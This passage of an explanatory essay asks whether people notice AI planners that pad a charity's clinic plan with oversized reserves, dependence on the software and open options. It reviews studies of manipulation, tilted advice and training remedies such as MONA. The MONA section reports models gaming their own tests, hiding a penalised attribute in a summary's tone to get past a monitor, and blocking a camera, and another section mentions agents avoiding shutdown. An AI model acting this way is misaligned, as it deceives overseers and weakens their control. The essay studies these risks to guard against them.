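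In the puzzle, a wrong plan broke a rule or left a ball in the wrong room, but a clinic plan with an oversized reserve breaks no rule and still opens the clinics. The closest parallel is an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. For the charity, generic checks might be adding up the budget and making sure the dates fit, and a plan with a $4 million reserve would pass both.

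A clearer layout may not be enough to make people notice these features. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but consequential errors when they read long lists of an agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

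Questions about a plan seem to work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Before deciding whether to accept the result, some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, and others considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to mental effort, although people found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

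This matters for excess because the charity needs to know what would happen without a given step. In the experiment, that was the less effective kind of question, and it is probably harder to answer about a clinic programme than about a piece of writing. A reader can imagine a report without its third paragraph, but estimating how often ten clinics would open with $3 million instead of $4 million requires a simulator or a lot of experience.

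### When a cleaner version is on the same page

The study that comes closest to showing people the leaner plan used chatbot replies instead of plans. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 short scenarios. Each scenario had two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative feature and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

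| Feature of the manipulative reply | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Product recommendations that the user had not asked for | 31 |
| A false claim to be a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| A needlessly long answer | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Material from undisclosed sources | 15 |

The paper gives two overall rates that don't match: 83% of all cases, and about 7.5 out of 11 scenarios per person, or 68%. The interviewer explained the pattern to participants who saw nothing wrong, so the higher rate may include people who agreed only after that. The table shows that 17 people recognised the flattery, but a later part of the paper counts 25.

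Participants had very favourable conditions for noticing manipulation, with a clean reply beside the manipulative one and a question that invited suspicion. Even so, 15 of the 34 missed the padding, the item on the list most similar to an unnecessary step in a plan. A director who reads four plans that all gather resources has no clean version to compare them with, and usually nobody asks whether something is wrong.

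Participants missed things for reasons that also apply to the charity. Some assumed a long answer was thorough, much as a director might assume a large reserve is a sign of good management. Others paid attention only to whether the reply did the job, which is roughly what a charity does when it compares plans by their chance of opening ten clinics.

The experiment also shows that comparing replies can help people notice a problem. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user's decision to stop taking their medication. One participant found this heart-warming and saw nothing to object to until they read the more responsible reply and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

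People don't always reject what they notice. In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. Some liked the flattery or found the answer more convenient. Similarly, a director might see that the planner has assigned itself twelve reviews and be glad of the help.

The high rate for product recommendations is the most encouraging result here on AI involvement. But in that scenario, a user asked which colour of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot listed branded lamps with prices. People would probably also notice if a plan told the charity to buy the planner's own software at a stated price. They may be less likely to notice an instruction in month six to stop keeping a paper book, because it looks nothing like an advertisement.

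### A tilt that one answer cannot reveal

The most relevant evidence on tendencies that show only across many plans concerns advice on questions with no agreed answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 such questions to six models, including whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, a user who leaned toward one side or the other asked for help thinking the question through.

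Two other models scored how strongly each reply supported either side, on a scale from −4 to +4. Let positive scores favour the side that the model had picked. If a reply scores a when the user leans toward that side and b when the user leans away from it, then

influence of the model's own position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the user's position = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a is +3 and b is +1, so the model's own position has an influence of 2 and the user's has an influence of 1. A user who leaned away sees only the reply that scored +1, which looks like mild disagreement. The tilt becomes clear only when somebody compares that reply with the one given to a user with the opposite view.

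When the user leaned away from the model's side, 46% of replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. A single critical reply is therefore weak evidence that the model disagrees with the user. For a user who starts out thinking the probability of disagreement is 50%, it raises that probability to only about 74%.

In 85% of their critical replies, the models didn't say that they had a view of their own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies and Muse Glimmer 30B in none. Users also couldn't find a model's tilt by asking it to argue for a particular side, because all six models argued for either side with almost no trace of their own position. Similarly, a planner that writes an excellent lean plan on request may still favour plans that accumulate resources when the charity just asks for the best plan.

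Pradhan and colleagues showed that there was something to notice, but they had no human readers, so they couldn't measure how often people would miss it. Only 20 of the questions were about how far to trust or rely on AI, and none asked for a long plan. The comparison with planners is also loose because a planner can propose large reserves out of habit, without taking any position on reserves.

Automated detectors might not reliably notice these features for readers. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested detectors of covert influence in models' answers. They became unreliable when the influence was rare and nobody had specified what kind to look for. When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds.

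A trained planner could put an oversized reserve in most of its plans, so rarity might not be the main difficulty. But somebody would still have to tell the program how large a reserve is too large, and that depends on the plans the charity hasn't seen.

### What people approve of at the time

Ratings also give some idea of what people object to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a language model to label conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over actions that ought to reflect the user's values. All three kinds received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation.

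Ratings differed when the conversation showed that the harm had actually happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Users who had acted against their own values, or had taken on judgements that weren't theirs, gave ratings well below average. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

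Handing over actions is the closest of the three kinds to AI involvement. People seemed content with it until they regretted the result. Similarly, a charity that rates a plan on the day it arrives doesn't yet know what the plan will lead to, and it may not regret depending on the software until it tries to stop using it.

This evidence is indirect because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left more for them to decide. They may also have wanted to hand over the decision, in which case a high rating doesn't mean they missed anything. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred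 in under 1% of those about software development. A clinic budget may be more like software development in this respect.

### Why real readers may do better

Chen et al. and He et al. both recruited their participants through a website for paid online studies. A charity would have an accountant, and perhaps a lawyer, whose jobs include looking for reserves and lock-in. An accountant can compare a reserve with the charity's policy, say six months of running costs, and ask about anything above it. A lawyer who reviews a software contract checks who owns the data, what format the supplier will return it in, and how much it costs to leave.

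Such experts are harder to mislead with a reserve that looks prudent, because they know how large a reserve normally is. They can also compare the plan with other organisations' budgets they remember, which partly makes up for the planner not offering a leaner plan. Their participation is a good reason not to assume that a charity's board would show the high trust reported in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

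However, no study appears to have tested how well such experts review plans written by AI. Each expert also tends to see only part of the plan. The accountant may question the central reserve but not the decision to stop keeping a paper book, which costs nothing. The lawyer may fix the software contract without adding up the contingencies in ten budgets. The six-month rule comes from ordinary practice, which may allow more than this programme needs.

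Another reason for optimism is that hidden influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for their everyday questions. After four weeks, some got a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which it openly tried to change their mind.

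Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, though the true effect could be zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

One reason was that the subject seldom came up. Although the platform had been changed to encourage economic topics, 40% of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income. But more exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, even though they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations.

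People who used the chatbot with hidden persuasion rated it 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade", on a five-point scale, than people who used the ordinary version. A difference of that size would appear if about one person in eight raised their rating by a point and the rest didn't change theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, though they trusted it as much as the others did. So the hidden persuasion had little effect, but most people may not have detected it.

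This is good evidence that a planner couldn't persuade a charity's board to want more AI by adding occasional remarks to its plans. It is much weaker evidence about reserves, because an oversized reserve doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. The charity chooses the plan for its chance of opening ten clinics and gets the reserve with it. The planner also doesn't have to wait for a chance to include a reserve, since every clinic plan has a budget.

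### Errors, manipulation and tilted advice as substitutes

The studies used three kinds of material in place of the features that matter here. Each resembles them in some ways.

| Material | What it shares with the features | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a plan | The reader has to pick out a few steps from many that look reasonable | An error threatens the goal, while an excess usually doesn't |
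| Manipulative replies | The feature comes with a useful answer and can pass for normal service | Manipulation works on the reader's beliefs or feelings, while a reserve can appear openly as a line in the budget |
| Tilted advice | The tendency shows only when somebody compares several answers | The questions have no correct answer, while excess has a definition once somebody estimates each plan's chance of success |

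The closest available evidence on whether readers notice resource-gathering comes from studies of whether they notice errors, but it is hard to say whether excess reserves would be easier or harder to spot. Participants missed many errors even though an error can ruin a plan, which gives people a strong reason to look for them. This suggests they would miss even more surpluses. However, a $4 million reserve is a single large number of a kind that people are used to questioning, whereas the flaw in the currency plan depended on a technical rule that participants had only just learned. A reader would probably notice the reserve, but these studies don't show whether the reader would recognise that $1 million of it is unnecessary.

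The indirect evidence is closest for AI involvement. People's responses to the padded answers and product recommendations suggest that they often miss it when an AI prolongs a conversation unnecessarily but notice an obvious sales pitch. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that people tend to approve of handing decisions to an AI, at least at first. But each of these features appeared in a single reply or conversation, whereas the charity's dependence on the software would build up over a year, through steps that different people might approve.

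There is hardly any evidence about option-keeping. None of these studies tested whether readers notice that a plan leaves too much undecided. In the clinic plan, option-keeping consists partly of leaving out a binding promise to each district. A district official might notice the omission straight away, because the official wants the promise. The charity's director, who chooses the plan, has less reason to look for it.

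## Other ways to train a planner, and what they change

Readers may overlook an oversized reserve, so developers have a reason to train planners that seldom propose one. Outcome training favours reserves because it credits earlier steps in a plan when the clinics are open later. The most direct remedy is to stop crediting earlier steps for later outcomes.

### Approval without credit from later results

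Farquhar and colleagues proposed foresight approval for a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted because it counts only the reward for the current step, while the overseer who approves the step looks further ahead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the system to choose the step that maximises the expected discounted return, where r₀ is the reward for the current step:

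r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With MONA, the step only has to maximise

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what the step led to, of how much it improves later prospects. Developers can implement this by cutting each attempt into single steps and training on each one as if the attempt ended there.

Suppose the planner proposes the clinic programme one stage at a time. Outcome training rewards its month-two proposal for clinics that open in year three, while MONA rewards that proposal only according to the programme director's grade for it.

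Grading the steps is not enough by itself if earlier steps also get credit for later rewards. The planner then learns to propose steps that look good to the director and raise its later score, perhaps in ways the director doesn't notice.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this, using a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its current action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the last reward, so the system has an incentive to control every later situation. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count for the action, so no path leads through later situations to a reward that counts.

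A planner trained this way gains nothing in month two from securing itself a larger role in month eighteen, but it still has an incentive to influence the director's approval. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out a planner that comes to care about later results for some other reason.

The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the planner writes the three-year plan in one answer and receives one grade, the plan is a single step, and the theorem doesn't protect against anything inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The developer could have the director grade the plan line by line during training. Consulting the planner at each stage of the real programme would also keep the steps small, but it would give the planner a continuing role.

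### A model that wrote its own tests

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a second model scored them from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. It then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The training set had 649 problems, and the researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

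After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model got the same feedback, except that the reward for its program did not count as reward for writing the tests. It earned less measured reward but did better on good tests the researchers had held back, and it solved the sorting problem by sorting the list.

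In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. In the invented data, an applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained in the ordinary way scored above the 70% that cash flow alone allows, because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

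The third setting resembles resource-gathering a little more, because the cheat requires preparation that earns reward only later. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera then sees the box and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training produced this cheat 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

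These results show that blocking credit from later rewards can remove a preparatory step that only those rewards reinforced. But in each case, the step was a way of cheating on a flawed reward. Keeping a reserve to help open clinics isn't cheating, and nobody has tested whether MONA makes reserves smaller.

### When the approver looks at results

The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they calculated the approval for loan summaries. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The fixed copy responded to the summary's tone, so the model in training once again learned to hide the applicant's nationality there.

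The charity would make this mistake if it ran each step its planner proposed through the clinic simulator and showed the director how many clinics opened. This would bring back outcome training, even though it seems more rigorous than the director's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval methods, from an overseer who predicts how a step would help them finish the job themselves to one who plays out the whole attempt and copies the final reward. They expect safety to fall as approval depends more on results.

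Developers can't ask a director to grade millions of steps, so they would probably train a model to imitate the director's grades. Heath tried learned approval in the camera game, using one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original runs. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything can't cheat, and most of the results come from single runs. The results therefore don't show whether learned approval is safe or merely uninformative.

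### An approver who also likes reserves

Under MONA, the planner's preference for reserves depends on what the director believes about them. Suppose the director grades plans by their apparent chance of success and thinks accumulating first adds ten percentage points, which is the true figure in the example. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, training then raises the share of accumulating plans from 20% to 65%, as outcome training does. If the director instead thinks accumulating first adds 15 points, the share rises to 83%.

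Another theorem from Farquhar and colleagues generalizes this point. If the approval equals each step's true value for the reward under the best possible policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for that reward. They see this as good news because it shows that short-sighted training need not make a system incompetent. But if the reward counts only clinics, a perfect approver would approve the fourth million dollars for the one percentage point it adds.

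MONA can still reduce excess in two ways. First, a step no longer gets credit just for being part of a successful plan. If every successful plan with a reserve also included scheduling software, the software would get a good grade only if the director saw a reason for it. Second, the director can mark a plan down for drawbacks that a count of clinics leaves out, such as being unable to drop the planner. An outcome reward could penalize that too, but someone would have to think of it beforehand and measure it.

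Farquhar and colleagues are frank about the method's limits, and each of them affects the clinic plan.

- **Single bad steps can still earn approval.** In the programming experiment, some MONA models wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. In the clinic plan, one line that moves all appointments into the planner's software could be enough to create dependence.
- **The planner can mislead the approver.** It gains from making a reserve sound necessary. Letting it explain its proposals gives the director more to go on, but also makes this kind of persuasion more likely.
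- **Good steps that nobody understands are lost.** The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. If opening the districts in some odd order would raise the chance of success, a planner trained on approval would probably not learn to propose it.

They also aren't guaranteed to prevent a series of steps that each look best at the time but together lead to a bad outcome. For example, a director who grades each step by the work it saves may approve moving bookings, then records, then test results into one system.

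They also don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating, and because MONA usually lowers the measured reward. The first reason is weaker for excess, which is harder to detect than cheating such as a program that returns a constant.

### Whether approval can match results

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assessed the idea in detail before it was called MONA, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023). He discusses a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, which differs somewhat from Ought's. In this version, the AI thinks for a limited time without access to the outside world, then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes grades the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the grade affects only the thinking that led to that proposal.

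Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem. An AI might gain a little power without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and get a reward that reinforces the behavior. This cycle can't start if no training signal passes through events in the real world. He expects the AI to learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but considers that much less dangerous.

He doubts that the method prevents an AI from developing long-term aims. To predict what an auditor will approve, the AI has to form expectations about the future, and it may come to care about the future it expects. Training would not remove such aims as long as they helped the AI pass the next audit.

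His main objection is that the AI would be much less capable. He imagines an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that a boss will then judge the email on how sensible it looked. This employee doesn't care whether the project succeeds, so the audit has to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from perhaps a million similar, reasonable ones. In one example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. The auditor could judge this question only by understanding much of the design work so far.

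Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because the auditor can't tell whether the AI already knows the answer. For example, the AI may say it is unsure about a laser safety standard and ask to buy a copy for $225. The director would have the same problem if the planner asked for residents' health records, which gathers resources, or advised waiting for another survey before signing a lease, which keeps options open.

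Byrnes concluded that the AI could lose so much capability that it could do nothing significant. He based this conclusion on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and warned that it might not hold for language models. He also worried that there were good answers to his complaints.

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA suggested one possible answer, that AI debaters could help a person compare possible steps. The commenter argued that misleading someone about a single step is harder than misleading them about the result of weeks of work. In the same discussion, the MONA team confirmed that their idea was the one Byrnes had described.

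In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes still rules out MONA mainly because he thinks it limits capability. After Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the MONA paper, objected that long-term aims "might" arise but were not inevitable, Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote. He also says that training on human feedback already resembles MONA. As far as he knows, so does much outcome training on mathematics and code, because the model can't affect the real world during an attempt. He thinks this resemblance has limited the damage so far, and that developers may give up these kinds of training to gain capability.

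His objection is less serious for a planner than for an AI that runs a project. The charity's director must read the plans and choose among them anyway, and knows the programme better than an outside auditor. A planner also explains its steps as part of the job. There is still some loss if the best plan depends on knowledge the director lacks. In the clinic example, the loss could reach ten percentage points if the director can't see why accumulating resources first helps. Nobody has compared the two kinds of training on long plans.

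### Penalising changes in power

A developer who wants to keep rewarding open clinics could subtract a penalty for gaining power. Alex Turner and his co-authors proposed a method of this kind in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In the form given by *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the agent's reward becomes

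R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ] / scale

Here R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The baseline action a₀ is usually to do nothing. The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The vertical bars mean that both gains and losses of ability are penalized, because if only losses counted, the agent could gain power without penalty.

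The method was designed to prevent side effects in general, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that it worked even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. The agents still earned their main reward and avoided side effects that nobody had listed. In the 2019 tests, agents with the penalty were also much easier to correct. A shut-down agent can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown greatly changes an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal and incurs a large penalty. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the first tests as simple problems, but adds that a later version with a single auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated environment.

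The problem is that the penalty applies to needed resources as well as surplus ones. Suppose we apply it to whole plans and measure the charity's abilities. The auxiliary goals are running a school and buying ambulances, and the charity would have a 25% chance of achieving each if it did nothing. The scale is the sum of those two chances, 0.5.

| Plan | Chance of ten clinics | Chance of each auxiliary goal | Penalty before applying λ |
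|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 50% | 20% | 0.2 |
| $3 million reserve | 59% | 45% | 0.8 |
| $4 million reserve | 60% | 55% | 1.2 |

If λ is below 0.025, the plan with $4 million scores highest. Between 0.025 and 0.15, the plan with $3 million does, which removes the excess and keeps the useful part of the reserve. Above 0.15, the lean plan scores highest and the charity gives up nine percentage points. The penalty therefore works well over a fairly wide range in this example, but finding that range requires the same estimates of success as calculating the excess directly.

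The penalty discourages large reserves. It can also discourage AI involvement if the developer measures what the planner, or the company that controls it, could do with its role in the clinics. But it may encourage keeping options open, because a binding promise to a district reduces the charity's ability to do other things. In the table, even the lean plan incurs a penalty for spending money on clinics. A planner trained this way might advise the charity to make no promises and keep its money uncommitted.

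### A predictor with no stake in the plan

Another approach is to train a system only to estimate each plan's chance of success. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader version called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would explain what it observes and attach probabilities to its answers.

Such a predictor can learn from past results without any reward for success. Suppose a plan's true chance of success is p, the predictor answers q, and training penalises the squared difference between q and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average penalty is

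(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The predictor can reduce only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. It does equally well by forecasting 60% for the accumulating plan and 50% for the lean one, and it gains nothing from the charity's choice between them. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the result. A forecast that persuaded donors to fund a plan would change p.

The features can return as soon as someone uses the predictor to search for the most promising plan. Ranking by success makes reserves more common among the chosen plans even when no one wants them, and a computer can rank far more plans than a person can read. Suppose one plan in a thousand takes control of the districts' health budgets, and these plans have the highest chance of success. A person who reads four plans will probably not see one. A search through 1,000 plans finds at least one 63% of the time, and a search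 through 5,000 finds one 99% of the time. Any search that finds one will select it, even if the predictor is accurate and the system that writes the plans rarely proposes one.

Training another model to write plans that the predictor rates highly would have the same effect as training on outcomes, with the forecast replacing the count of clinics. If the predictor overrated reserves, the effect would be stronger.

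The same predictor could also help show when a plan uses more than it needs, since it can estimate the success of plans that nobody has carried out. The charity could ask for estimates for the accumulating plan with $3 million instead of $4 million, or with a paper appointment book, and then choose the leanest version within two percentage points of the best. So how the charity chooses between plans matters as much as the absence of an outcome reward. But the estimates would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 59% from 60%, and a predictor trained on a few hundred real programmes could not achieve that.

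### Asking for what the plan leaves out

The charity can also change what it asks for, without retraining anything. It could make three requests of any planner.

The first request is for the leanest plan with a similar chance of success: "Give me your best plan, then the plan that holds the least money and whose chance of success is within two percentage points of the best plan's." This helps because a surplus is often visible only beside a leaner plan. The charity should make the request separately for money, data and the planner's own role, since the plan that holds the least money may rely most on software.

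The second is for a list of everything left over at the end, including unspent money, unused building options, stored patient data and contracts that are still running. Something left over may still have been worth having. In the example, the fourth million raises the chance of success by one percentage point, so it might save one programme in a hundred and sit unspent in the other ninety-nine. The list would show the charity what it was paying for that point. A planner could hide a surplus by spending it, for instance on better furniture, so the list also needs to show what each large purchase contributed.

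The third request is for an estimate of how much money it would cost to drop the AI at months six, twelve and twenty-four, and how many weeks clinics would be closed. If both figures are close to zero at month six but reach $200,000 and eight weeks by month twenty-four, the director can see a dependence on the AI that isn't visible in any single step. The director may also find a cheap fix in the answer, such as a monthly copy of the appointment records in a format that other software can read.

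Nobody appears to have tested any of these requests on AI-written plans, and the closest evidence is mixed. Results from Pradhan and colleagues and from Hoscilowicz suggest a planner that tends to accumulate resources could still write a good lean plan when asked. But Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people what would happen if a step were different was not the best way to reduce overreliance. The requests here at least ask the planner that question instead of the reader.

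The planner supplies these figures, and it may overlook leaner plans that it rarely writes or underestimate how hard its software is to replace. If developers later reward planners for short lists of leftovers and low exit costs, the planners may learn to report small numbers without making leaner plans. The charity can check some answers cheaply by giving the same requests to another company's planner, asking its own accountant to price the leftovers, and running one clinic for a week without the software.
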